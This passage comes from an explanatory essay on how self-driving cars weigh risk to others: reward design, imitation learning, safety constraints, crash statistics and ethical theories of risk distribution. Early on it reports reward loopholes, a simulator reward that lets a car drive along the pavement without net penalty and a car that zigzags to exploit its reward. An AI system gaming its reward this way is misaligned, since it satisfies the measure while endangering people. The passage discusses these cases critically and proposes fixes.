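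The remaining checks cover loopholes and how researchers design and report their rewards. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Trial and error can remove obvious faults, but it fits the reward to the streets and algorithm used in the test, and nobody knows how the car will drive with that reward on other streets or with another algorithm. Only one of the ten publications described its reward and training set-up in full.

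A reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, contains a less obvious loophole. According to Knox and colleagues' appendix, the car loses 2 points as it moves fully onto the pavement, because the formula penalises the change in how much of the car overlaps the pavement. The car regains those points when it returns to the road, because the change is then negative. Apart from a small effect of discounting later rewards, the car therefore receives no net penalty for driving a hundred metres along the pavement. Penalising each second spent there would remove the loophole.

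The zigzagging car that Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser cite exploited its reward more visibly. A single car can presumably hold back traffic in every lane by weaving between them. The planner's objective would have included the danger and alarm to the drivers behind, so weaving would have scored badly unless the benefit to traffic was very large.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of the reward in money, as the net gain or loss to everyone affected. This is close to the planner's objective, and they knew of no driving project that had used such a reward for training. Using money would replace hand-tuned weights with figures that outsiders could check, such as the official value of a statistical life. Designers would still have to decide what to measure. Breaking a traffic law, for instance, can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and also imposes costs on the police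 and the courts.

Later reviews suggest that methods for checking driving rewards have not advanced much. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive validation method, only a manual approach with eight checks. It judged driving too complex for anyone to search by hand for every unwanted incentive, and proposes, as a starting point, software that generates critical scenes automatically. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) reports that many studies include safety in the reward, but few include explicit ethical reasoning, such as how to divide risk between people.

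### Copying people, then correcting the copy

An end-to-end driving model is a single trained system that turns sensor data into a path or into steering and braking. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, a paper on virtue ethics and self-driving cars, says that training such models centres on behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation. The algorithm shows the model a recorded scene, compares the model's action with the human driver's, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

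Suppose the recorded drivers passed vans like these at 35 km/h. The model learns to do the same, although the planner's best speed in the van case was 30 km/h. Under the same assumptions, 35 km/h would be the best speed if a death were valued at $6.4 million instead of $14 million, if drivers gave a stranger's death 46% of its full weight, or if they judged the danger to be 46% of its true level. The recordings contain only the speed, so the model copies it whatever the drivers' reason.

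Behaviour cloning also treats errors differently from a planner. A basic version penalises the model equally for passing the vans half a metre closer than the human did and half a metre further out, even though passing closer puts a child in more danger. Engineers can give dangerous errors more weight, and those weights set how much safety counts in training.

Developers can also choose which drivers the car learns to copy. The paper on driving phronesis (Greek for "practical wisdom") argues for training cars to behave as a virtuous driver would. A planner would instead select or reweight recordings by the expected social cost of the driving they show. Both approaches require someone to judge the drivers first, and careful drivers may have faced fewer of the emergencies the model needs to learn from.

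Reinforcement learning can then alter the copied policy. The car already drives competently, which avoids the problem of an algorithm that learns never to set off. Engineers usually limit how far the policy may move from human driving, for example by maximising

expected reward − β × (difference from the human policy).

With a very large β, the car keeps passing the vans at 35 km/h, and with β at zero it would slow to 30 if training worked perfectly. At values in between, the planner's reward may have little influence, because slowing from 35 to 30 reduces the expected social cost by only about half a cent per pass, and a modest penalty for departing from human habits could outweigh that. Even if engineers gave the car a correct planner's reward, it could therefore still drive at roughly human speeds.

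Some models let engineers set the objective after training. EPFL's *When self-driving cars become socially intelligent* describes world models, which learn to predict how a scene will develop and can generate several options, such as braking or changing lanes. If a separate cost function chooses among these options, engineers can change the weight given to safety without retraining the rest of the system. If the model's own learned preferences determine the choice, the trade-off is contained in the network, and outsiders can find it only by observing how the car drives.

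### Limits the car may not cross

Engineers can put hard constraints around any of these policies. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. It turns ideas such as keeping a safe distance and taking care where visibility is poor into formulas. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

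d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w is the speed of the front car. The formula allows for the rear car to accelerate at a rate a during its response time ρ and then brake at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of up to B. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the response time is half a second, a is 3 m/s², b is 4 and B is 8. The minimum gap is then 24.9 metres. If the engineer assumes the front car can brake no harder than 6 m/s², the gap shrinks to 20.8 metres. The shorter gap lets more cars use the road but leaves less room if the front car brakes harder than expected.

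The formulas are meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash for which it would be to blame, as long as other people behave within the assumed limits. A social planner, however, counts harm regardless of who is to blame. Two manoeuvres can both satisfy the formulas even though one puts a careless pedestrian in much more danger, so the car still needs a cost function to choose between them.

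The van case shows why assumptions about other people matter so much. Suppose a rule stricter than Mobileye's required the car always to be able to stop for a child who steps out two metres ahead. With a half-second response and braking at 6 m/s², the car could go no faster than about 10 km/h. Delay alone would then cost 20 cents per pass, compared with a total cost of 8.3 cents at 30 km/h. The planner would choose 10 km/h only if the price of a death were about $3.4 billion. A usable constraint has to assume that some children who could step out will not, and its designers accept a risk when they decide which cases to exclude.

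### A dial from selfish to altruistic

Schwarting and colleagues made the weight on others an explicit setting in 2019, using an idea from social psychology called social value orientation. An angle φ determines how much an agent cares about its own outcome and about someone else's:

utility = cos φ × own outcome + sin φ × other's outcome

At 0° the agent is selfish, at 45° it counts both equally, and at 90° it counts only the other person. The weight on others relative to oneself is tan φ. Applied to the van case, where all the delay falls on the passenger and all the harm on people outside, the angle gives these speeds:

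| Angle | Weight on others | Lowest-cost speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | No limit |
| 15° | 0.27 | 39 |
| 30° | 0.58 | 33 |
| 45° | 1 | 30 |
| 60° | 1.7 | 27 |
| 75° | 3.7 | 23 |
| 90° | No weight on self | 0 |

The planner's setting is 45°. A moderate error in either direction changes the car's speed by a few kilometres an hour, but the extreme settings are useless because the car has no reason to slow down at one and no reason to move at the other.

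Schwarting and colleagues used the angle mainly to estimate how selfish nearby human drivers were, so that a car could judge who would let it merge. This reduced errors in predicting human drivers' paths by 25%, which is evidence that the angle describes something real about drivers. The result doesn't show which angle a car itself should use, or how many injuries a different angle would prevent.

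### Tests of planners that count other people

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp built an early planner that divides risk between road users, described in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). The planner combines four ethical principles, including reducing total risk and giving priority to whoever is worst off. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo replied in 2023 that some of these principles could conflict.

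Suppose one manoeuvre gives a child 3 units of risk and a passenger 1, while another gives each of them 2.5. The first has the lower total, but the second is better for the worst-off person. A planner minimising expected social cost would choose the first. A car that considers both total risk and the risk to the worst-off person could choose either, depending on how it weights them, and there are no official values for those weights.

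*Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) compared a new planner that considers overall risk with a baseline in 2,000 scenes from CommonRoad, a public library of driving scenarios. The new planner completed more scenes and caused less total harm. The lower harm is encouraging but partly to be expected, because a planner that aims to reduce overall risk should do well on a measure of total harm.

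Tolksdorf and colleagues' test, also on CommonRoad scenes, isolates the effect of the weight on others more cleanly, because every version of the car runs the same software except for the risk term. The selfish, altruistic and averaging versions correspond roughly to 0°, 90° and 45° on the dial. The researchers ran each of the 683 scenes seven times, once with the selfish car and three times with each of the others, assuming in turn that other road users had low, moderate or high uncertainty about what the car would do.

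In one scene, the car had to turn left across traffic at a T-junction. The selfish version turned before another vehicle arrived, while the other two stopped to let a vehicle pass. In a merging scene, the car that averaged the risks accelerated into a narrow gap when it estimated that the other drivers could predict its movements well. When it estimated that they could not, it slowed down and took a larger gap further back.

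Counting everyone's risk barely reduced the car's progress. The table gives the average distance in metres that the car covered in each type of scene, with ranges for the three levels of uncertainty.

| Scenes | Own risk only | Average of both | Others' risk only |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-junctions (547) | 52.3 | 51.7–52.0 | 46.4–51.2 |
| Merging (71) | 92.6 | 91.6–94.2 | 91.0–99.7 |
| US highway (65) | 109.0 | 108.2–109.5 | 101.4–110.0 |

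At T-junctions, the averaging car covered at most 1.2% less distance than the selfish one, while the car that counted only others' risk covered up to 11% less. In that case it was also closer to the nearest vehicle, at 3.6 metres on average compared with 4.1 for the selfish car, so giving way more often did not always leave more room.

The averaging car reduced other people's risk while losing so little distance that much of the danger a selfish car creates may be removable without slowing traffic much. But the test measured risk using the same quantity that the software was minimising, rather than a count of injuries. That quantity depends on collision energy, so it largely leaves out the difference between hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. Four-fifths of the scenes were T-junctions, and the example plans cover only two seconds, or about 17 metres at 30 km/h. A car approaching parked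 vans would need to start slowing earlier than that to do so comfortably.

The predictions inside the simulation were also unreliable. Tolksdorf and colleagues found that their prediction program often produced physically impossible movements and understated the uncertainty in the first moments of its predictions. When a prediction exceeded an acceleration limit, they replaced it with the assumption that the vehicle would keep its speed and rate of turn. The other vehicles also did not react to the car, whereas a human driver might have closed the narrow gap in the merging scene.

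*Empowering safer socially sensitive autonomous vehicles using human-plausible cognitive encoding* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests a planner that weights road users by category. The planner calculates a risk for each road user, multiplies it by the weight for that category, and combines the results into a single "behavioral belief" that guides the car's decision. HKUST, the Hong Kong university involved, compares this to a skilled driver at a junction who protects pedestrians first, slightly reducing the safety of nearby vehicles, and attends to the vehicles once the pedestrians are safe.

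In 2,000 CommonRoad scenes, the planner reduced overall risk by 26.3% and risk to vulnerable road users by 22.9%. In the scenes that ended in accidents, protection improved by 8.3% for the car itself, 17.6% for all road users and 51.7% for vulnerable ones. So accidents harmed pedestrians and cyclists much less severely, but their overall risk fell slightly less than everyone's. The accident figures can mislead because two planners can crash in different scenes. A planner that avoided only the mild crashes would look worse on average harm per accident, even though it had hurt fewer people.

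Category weights also go beyond the planner's objective. Weighting everyone equally already protects pedestrians more, because the same impact injures them more severely. If the risk figure includes that difference, an extra weight for pedestrians counts their fragility twice. In the van case, tripling the weight on people outside the car would lower the best speed from 30 to 24 km/h. Somebody could defend the extra weight on the grounds that pedestrians did not choose the risk, but it would be a judgement about fairness, not a more accurate measure of cost.

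None of these percentages translates directly into fewer casualties on real streets, because the test scenes do not contain situations in the same proportions as real driving. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test has 100 merges with 10 units of risk each and 100 passes of parked vans with 1 unit each. A new planner cuts the risk of a merge to 6 units but raises the risk of a pass to 1.2, so the total falls by 35%, from 1,100 to 720. If a real fleet passes 50 vans for every merge, the new planner raises the total risk of one merge and 50 passes by 10%, from 60 units to 66.

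## Should a car minimise expected social cost at all?

A fleet that followed the planner's objective in the van case would pass at about 30 km/h and still kill somebody once in roughly 830 million passes. Its operator would know this in advance and accept it in return for shorter trips. The argument for letting the operator do so has three premises:

1. Governments already weigh road deaths against time and money, and they are right to.
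2. A driving policy controls millions of trips, so people should judge it as they would a rule, by its overall results, and not as they would judge a single act.
3. Before people know whether they will meet the car as passengers, drivers or pedestrians, the policy with the lowest total cost is in most people's interest.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is an accurate description, as the official prices for deaths and travel time show. But governments answer to voters for the trade-offs they make and robotaxi companies don't, so the fact that governments make them doesn't establish that companies may. Regulators also do more than add up costs. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that the usual test in the US and the EU is whether a risk is unreasonable, while in Britain it is whether the risk is as low as reasonably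 practicable. The British test generally requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes, whereas a planner would reject any precaution whose cost exceeded its benefit.

The second premise is stronger. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* that human drivers settle trade-offs case by case, whereas self-driving cars must encode them for every vehicle. One of their examples is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing with a poor view. A driver who approaches slightly too fast one evening adds a risk too small to notice, but a fleet that does so every day will eventually kill someone.

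However, a driving policy affects who is harmed as well as the total amount of harm. If it slightly raises the risk to people who walk out between parked vehicles, the same people face that extra risk every day, and the company can work out roughly who they are. The scale of the policy makes it sensible to count total harm, but it also makes it harder to ignore who suffers that harm.

The economist John Harsanyi defended something like the third premise in the 1950s. He argued that someone with an equal chance of being anybody in a society would want the highest average welfare, which in a fixed population also means the highest total. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, the philosopher Berkey reaches a similar result for traffic. He argues that people generally can't predict which side of a conflict they will be on, so cars that minimise total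 harm tend to spread the risk evenly beforehand. He allows for exceptions, such as a person who regularly drives a road in only one direction, if the least harmful manoeuvre there usually endangers traffic going that way.

People who walk and never ride are a bigger exception. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, faster driving saves each of 900 riders $30 worth of time a year and imposes $10 worth of extra risk on all 1,000 as pedestrians. The total cost falls by $17,000, but while each rider is $20 better off, each of the 100 people who never ride is $10 worse off. Somebody who didn't know which group they would be in would choose the faster policy, because they could expect to gain $17, but the 100 know they never ride. Together, the riders could compensate them for $1,000 a year and still be much better off. Unless somebody arranges that payment, the third premise is true only of the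 riders.

### What "safer on average" leaves open

Berkey proposes that carmakers spread the risks of the road as equally as possible unless there is a compelling moral reason not to, a principle he calls Fair Risk Distribution. Reducing total harm counts as such a reason, so his principle seldom conflicts with the planner's objective. He is mainly arguing against cars that systematically put their own occupants first. If early owners of self-driving cars are richer than average, as he expects, such cars would shift danger from richer people to poorer ones.

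One reply to Berkey is that even a self-driving car that favours its buyer might be safer for everyone than a human driver, which would leave nobody worse off than today. He agrees that such cars would be better than no change, but doubts that these are the only options. He thinks buyers would accept self-driving cars that did not favour them if they learnt how much safer the cars were overall.

Koopman and Widen argue more broadly that reducing total deaths compared with human driving (net risk) is necessary but insufficient. They quote the transport researcher Noah Goodall's example of a self-driving car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. They also cite the European Commission's 2020 ethics report, which recommends that no category of road user should face a higher risk, even if the total falls.

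A planner can partly answer this, because the objective is to find the available policy with the lowest expected social cost, not just one that beats human drivers. If the company could save the 1,000 occupants without killing the extra 100 pedestrians, at a reasonable cost, the planner would require it to. The same answer covers what Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. They imagine cars with 10% fewer deaths than the average vehicle, where automatic emergency braking accounts for the whole improvement and the self-driving software makes the cars more dangerous than they would be with a human driver. Such a fleet does better than the average human-driven vehicle but fails the planner's test. Disagreement remains where protecting the 100 would raise social cost overall, because the planner then accepts the transfer and the European recommendation forbids it.

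Whether self-driving cars have transferred risk in this way is partly an empirical question. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four US urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report minor crashes that human drivers rarely report, so the researchers read 736 crash narratives and kept the 159 in which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06.

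Waymo's own published comparison covers 220.6 million miles up to March 2026. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, it counts only crashes in which somebody reported an injury. The table shows both results for these groups. The expected figures are the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Crashes involving | IIHS: actual | IIHS: expected | IIHS: ratio (95% interval) | Waymo: actual | Waymo: expected |
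|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) | 6 | 81 |
| Cyclists | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) | 9 | 56 |
| Motorcyclists | 1 | 2.5 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) | 6 | 38 |

The IIHS figures alone don't show whether cyclists were safer or less safe around Waymo's cars, because the interval runs from 62% fewer crashes to more than three times as many. The absence of deaths isn't informative either. Human drivers would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had none about a third of the time.

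Waymo's larger count is stronger evidence. The company raised its expected figures to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that human drivers never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the expected number for cyclists drops from 56 to about 38, which is still four times the actual number. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used federal crash reports and lists their identifiers so that others can repeat the work. Unless that analysis contains a serious error, pedestrians and cyclists as groups have shared in the improvement, and Goodall's pattern has not appeared in Waymo's fleet.

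Comparisons by broad category can still miss harm concentrated in a narrower group. Koopman and Widen imagine total deaths halving while every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus, and neither comparison would reveal this. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes its car was involved in without contact, because police records do not list such vehicles. Berkey had described how a car could cause such a crash by swerving to protect its occupants and sending a truck into somebody else.

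Empty cars also lower the injury figures. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. With fewer people on board, fewer get hurt. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't come from how the car drives, and it doesn't make the car any safer for people outside it.

Crash counts also omit many of the costs in the planner's formula. Streetsblog, a news site about transport, lists robotaxis that block cycle lanes, obstruct emergency crews or pass school buses. A stationary robotaxi that forces a cyclist into traffic puts her in more danger even if nothing hits her.

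Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of US state highway safety offices, thinks people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive. That is sensible advice for deciding whether to allow the cars on the road, but it is less useful for choosing how they should drive, because we can't infer from a 68% lower crash rate what would happen if the same cars passed parked vans 5 km/h more slowly. The human average is also too easy a benchmark for that purpose, since it includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues caution that a fleet with a lower crash rate than human drivers is not necessarily "safe".

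### People who gain nothing from the trip

The child behind the vans gets nothing from the passenger's journey. One could object that it is wrong to endanger her even slightly so that somebody else can arrive a few seconds sooner. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took a related view of crashes in 2017. Koopman and Widen report that its ninth rule opposes transferring harm to people who don't directly benefit from the automation.

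Most people outside the car benefit from traffic in general, because they ride at other times, receive deliveries and may one day need an ambulance. This answers the objection for the 900 riders in the imaginary town, but only partly for the other 100. A second answer is that an absolute right not to face risk for other people's convenience would rule out all driving, since even a car at walking pace can injure somebody.

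Berkey's version avoids that result because it concerns how to divide risk among road users. Pedestrians expose nobody to danger merely by using the road, and cyclists expose others to little. People who choose to travel by car create most of the danger and enjoy the benefit, so where possible they should bear more of the risk. He suggests it might therefore be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even to save several occupants from very serious harm.

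In everyday driving, Berkey's argument would support weighting harm to pedestrians and cyclists above one. In the van case, tripling the weight on people outside the car lowered the best speed from 30 to 24 km/h, so the practical effect would be moderate. But the weight can't be calculated from his reasoning. He also says that if self-driving cars were safer and cost no more to use, people who still chose to drive themselves would be creating avoidable danger, and a self-driving car could favour its own occupants over them to some extent. The weight on a human driver would therefore depend on the price of a robotaxi ride.

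### Adding, multiplying or protecting the worst off

The planner's formula adds everyone's costs together, but economists have other ways to combine them. In *Optimal program for autonomous driving under Bentham- and Nash-type social welfare functions*, Kinjo and Ebina (2017) use two functions, a Bentham-type that adds up people's welfare and a Nash-type that multiplies it. Multiplying favours more equal outcomes. For example, welfare levels of 5 and 5 have the same sum as 9 and 1, but a larger product.

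The philosopher Derek Leben proposed a third rule in 2017, based on John Rawls's theory of justice. The car estimates everyone's chance of survival under each manoeuvre, then picks the manoeuvre for which the lowest of these chances is highest.

Suppose a car has three options in an emergency and measures each person's welfare by their chance of survival. The table gives the risk of death for three people, A, B and C, under each option.

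| Option | A | B | C | Sum of risks | Product of survival chances | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0.600 | 40% |
| 2 | 30% | 12% | 0% | 42% | 0.616 | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.512 | 20% |

A car that minimises the sum takes option 1, with 0.40 expected deaths. A car that maximises the product takes option 2, and one that follows Leben's rule takes option 3, which has the most expected deaths at 0.60.

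These risks are far larger than those of everyday driving. If every risk in the table were a million times smaller, the sum and the product would both favour option 1, because the product of survival chances would be almost exactly one minus the sum of the risks. So for speeds, gaps and yielding, it makes almost no difference whether the car adds or multiplies survival chances. It would make a difference if welfare included income or health, because a given loss reduces the product twice as much when it falls on someone with half the welfare. But a car has no good way to tell how well off a pedestrian is, and few people would want it to guess.

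Leben's rule still favours option 3 however small the risks are. He designed it for unavoidable collisions, and it works badly outside them. Beside the parked vans, the child has the highest risk of death, and the rule ignores the passenger's time, so the car would keep slowing until somebody else was in greater danger than the child. It might stop before reaching that point.

Geoff Keeling argued in 2018 that the rule gives too much weight to the worst-off person even in collisions. In an extreme case, a car following the rule would impose a 20% risk of death on each of a thousand people to spare one person a 21% risk, raising expected deaths from 0.21 to 200. Harsanyi had made a similar complaint about Rawls's principle in 1975, saying that anyone who took it seriously could never cross a street.

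Keeling's objection is convincing against a rule based only on the worst-off person. It does not show that the plain sum is correct, because a car could give extra weight to whoever faces the most risk without ignoring everyone else. The plain sum is easier to defend in everyday driving, where each person's risk on each pass is tiny. But one person's risk can still become substantial over a year, and the formula for a single pass does not include that accumulated risk.

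### Acts that no saving could justify

Another objection is that some acts are wrong however much they reduce social cost. Koopman and Widen observe that courts do not decide guilt by statistics, and that somebody who has saved 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want computer drivers to obey traffic laws, and think companies that find a law too strict should lobby to change it.

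They also suggest a hard constraint for emergencies. Once the software estimates that the car is reasonably likely to hurt someone, it may try to reduce the harm but may not choose a manoeuvre that hurts anyone who was not already in danger. A car heading for a tree would not be allowed to swerve into a pedestrian, even to save several occupants. They admit that this rule could lead to more deaths overall, but it is simple to define, and there is no agreement on anything better.

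The constraint needs the words "reasonably likely" because ordinary driving constantly shifts small risks from one person to another. When a car moves out to give the child behind the vans more room, it slightly endangers oncoming drivers who were not in danger before. Banning every such shift would forbid careful driving, so the ban has to be limited to likely harm. That requires a threshold, and any threshold will look arbitrary to someone whose risk falls just below it.

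A social planner also has reasons to adopt some hard limits. Other people can predict a car that always stops at red lights, which helps keep them safe. Limits also protect against large errors in the estimated probability of a death, so a planner who distrusts the estimates would want the car to obey certain rules even when it calculates that breaking them would lower expected social cost.

Suryana and colleagues showed 18 specialists a video in which a car taking a passenger to a meeting comes up behind a cyclist moving at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking. The other lane is currently empty, but no safe place to pass is in view. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the law, and the framework drawn from their answers allows a car to break a rule when following it strictly would undermine something more important. Koopman and Widen, however,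 would have the car wait. The interviewees were mostly academics whom the researchers found through their own contacts and referrals, so their informed opinions don't establish what experts in general believe.

At invented speeds, following the cyclist at 20 km/h instead of 40 for half a kilometre delays the passenger by 45 seconds, worth 25 cents at $20 an hour. At $14 million per death, and ignoring injuries and the cyclist's comfort, crossing the lines is worthwhile only if it causes fewer than one death in 56 million overtakes. Highway authorities paint such lines where drivers can't see far enough ahead, which is also where it would be hardest to show that the risk was that low. In this case the hard constraint is probably a good approximation to the planner's objective. On a long straight with a clear view, obeying the lines would delay the passenger and prevent very little harm.

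### Minimising cost within limits

These objections are compatible with much of the planner's objective. They are reasons to forbid certain acts and to care when the risk keeps falling on the same person. Under a mixed position that accepts both, the car minimises expected social cost but may not commit certain prohibited acts or exceed a cap on the risk it imposes on any one person.

British regulation of industrial hazards offers a precedent. In guidance from 2001, the Health and Safety Executive suggested that a member of the public should not normally face an annual risk of death above one in 10,000 from an activity carried on for society's benefit. Below that limit, the regulator weighs the remaining risk against the cost of reducing it.

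Suppose 500 self-driving cars pass the vans every day at 30 km/h, and only one child ever crosses there. At 1.2 deaths per billion passes, her yearly risk of being killed is about one in 4,600, roughly nine times the average person's risk of dying on Britain's roads. A cap of one in 10,000 would require the cars to slow to about 25 km/h, at an additional net cost of a little under $1,000 a year. If 50 children shared the danger equally, each would face a risk of one in 230,000, and the cars could continue at 30 km/h. Expected deaths at 30 km/h are the same in both cases, so a planner who only added up costs would not slow the cars in either.

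A cap as strict as one in 100,000 would mean driving at 14 km/h for the single child. This would cost about $11,000 a year in lost time, or about $68 million for each expected death prevented, almost five times the official American price. Supporters of such a cap have to explain why this child should get so much more protection than the 50 children who share the same total risk. Their best answer is that she bears nearly all of the danger for a convenience that mostly benefits other people.

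A single car couldn't apply the cap on each person's risk, because it has no data on how often a particular child crosses the street or how many other cars have passed that day. The operator would have to set speeds for each street, using an estimate of the most exposed person's habits. Two fleets could each stay within the limit and together expose that person to twice the permitted risk, so a public authority would have to divide the allowance among the companies.

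## Should the car be neutral towards risk?

A cap on the risk to any one person rules out some driving policies, but the car still has to choose among the rest. If it minimises expected social cost, it is risk-neutral in that cost. Thoma points out that engineers usually make machines risk-neutral without discussing it, by programming or training them to get the highest average score.

Someone who maximises average value can still be cautious, as Thoma explains in a talk on the same argument. Suppose the value of money to someone rises with its square root, so that each further pound matters less to her than the one before. A guaranteed £100 is then worth 10 units to her and £300 is worth 17.3, so a 50% chance of £300 is worth only 8.7 on average and she takes the £100. Thoma is concerned with caution that can't be explained this way, which she calls pure risk aversion. The explanation doesn't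 apply to lives, because the third person saved matters as much as the first. A car that counts every death equally and minimises the average number of deaths therefore can't show pure risk aversion.

### One rescue and a hundred rescues

In one of Thoma's cases, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, so a risk-neutral centre takes it. Thoma expects that many human coordinators would choose to save the one person for certain, even with time to think, and she considers that choice neither irrational nor immoral. For anyone who disagrees, she lowers the chance of saving three to 34%. The gamble then saves 1.02 people on average, still slightly more than one, but it is hard to say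 what would be wrong with declining it.

Thoma concludes that if the centre acts as a moral proxy for the person who would otherwise have decided, it should be able to share that person's caution. The same goes for a self-driving car and its user.

A designer, however, decides many such cases at once. Over 100 independent rescues, the certain option saves 100 people and the gamble saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma does the same calculation for the lane change described earlier, in which staying in lane risked one life and moving over risked two. Over 100,000 encounters, cars that stay in lane kill 300 people on average, while cars that move over kill 200, with about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250. A designer responsible for the total would have to be extremely risk-averse to make the cars stay in lane.

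The closer the options are in expected lives saved, the more repetitions are needed. With the 34% chance, 100 gambles save fewer people than 100 certain rescues nearly half the time, and it takes about 27,000 rescues for the gamble to be 99% certain to do better. Thoma claims only that the advantage becomes nearly certain at some point, which is right, but a small fleet might never face a rare situation often enough to reach that point.

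A simpler example shows how the odds change. Option A causes 1 unit of harm for certain. Option B causes 8 units with probability 0.1 and otherwise none, so it causes 0.8 units on average. We assume for now that the encounters are independent.

| Encounters | Cost of A | Average cost of B | Chance that B costs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 10% |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 26% |
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 20% |
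| 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | Under one in a trillion |

Repetition makes B look worse at first, because two bad outcomes in ten encounters are enough to make it cost more than A. Over n encounters, B's average advantage is 0.2n, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of 2.4√n. At 10,000 encounters, the advantage averages 2,000 and the standard deviation is 240. B would cost more than A only if more than 1,250 encounters went badly, and the average is 1,000.

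Somebody who declines one gamble but accepts a hundred of them may seem inconsistent. The economist Paul Samuelson raised this puzzle in 1963, and Thoma agrees that expected utility theory can't easily accommodate both choices. But she argues that nobody makes both with self-driving cars, because the user faces one choice while the designer faces all of them.

She accepts that neutrality may also make sense for a user who faces the same risky choice very often. In everyday driving, small costs such as late arrivals and hard braking even out over a year of commuting, but deaths don't. At the van case's rate of 1.2 deaths per billion passes, somebody whose car passed parked vans ten times a day for 50 years would have about a 0.02% chance of killing anyone. Only a large fleet makes enough trips for its death rate to come close to the expected rate.

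### Acting for the user or for the designer

In a shorter article from 2021, Thoma says it isn't obvious to her whose proxy the machine should be, and that the answer may vary with the context. A reader commented that if an individual could reasonably choose either rescue, engineers can't get a definite answer from the individual's point of view. This is a fair objection to a single standard setting, but a weaker one to letting each user choose.

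Thoma's full paper gives several reasons for making the machine its user's proxy. If users will have to take responsibility for what their cars do, it seems unfair to give them a policy that makes sense only across a whole fleet. Users are also closer to the harm, since they decide to make the trip, may witness the crash and have to live with the memory. The reason she calls promising is liberal neutrality, the idea that governments and companies shouldn't impose one answer where reasonable people disagree. Leaving the decision to individuals is one way to respect that idea, and she thinks supporters of user-selectable ethics settings should want a setting for risk too. She rejects the simpler argument that a fixed setting would be paternalistic, because taking a decision away from someone is paternalistic only if it was theirs to make, which is the point in dispute.

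Liberal neutrality is less persuasive when the danger falls on strangers. In the lane-change case, staying gives one stranger a 0.3% chance of dying, and moving over gives two others a 0.1% chance each. The user wants to stay to rule out two deaths at once, but the spread of the total makes no difference to the strangers' own prospects, since each stranger's prospects depend only on their own chance of dying. Someone who didn't know which of the three they would be would want the car to move over. Thoma could answer that society already leaves this choice to human drivers. But she notes that this is partly because human drivers have no time to reflect and won't accept being micromanaged, and neither reason applies to software.

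The main reason for making the car the designer's or regulator's proxy is that designers do in fact decide for the whole fleet. To build a cautious car on each user's behalf, they would have to disregard extra deaths that they could predict. Thoma also draws on Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, who argue that it is partly luck whether a given car ever meets a dangerous situation, so it would be unfair to blame only the unlucky owner when others used the same software in the same way. They would hold all the users collectively responsible, and Thoma adds that holding the company responsible would also solve the problem.

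This answer has two drawbacks. Machines would sometimes act against what a thoughtful person in the same position would have chosen, and companies and governments would control decisions that individuals used to make. A cautious user would get nothing in return. Everybody can gain from a common driving style when cars affect one another, as in a traffic jam, but in Thoma's cases one car's choice doesn't affect the others.

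Many writers on AI ethics say that designers and users share responsibility for what AI systems do. Thoma finds this hard to maintain when the two groups' positions call for different software. Anyone who will have to answer for a choice can fairly ask engineers to consider it from their position, but engineers can't do this for both designers and users. If cautious cars cause more deaths overall, designers can complain that they only followed users' wishes. If risk-neutral cars often save nobody when they could have saved one person for certain, users can complain that they would never have made that choice. Negotiation doesn't solve this, because the two groups would first have to agree whether they were negotiating about one encounter or 100,000.

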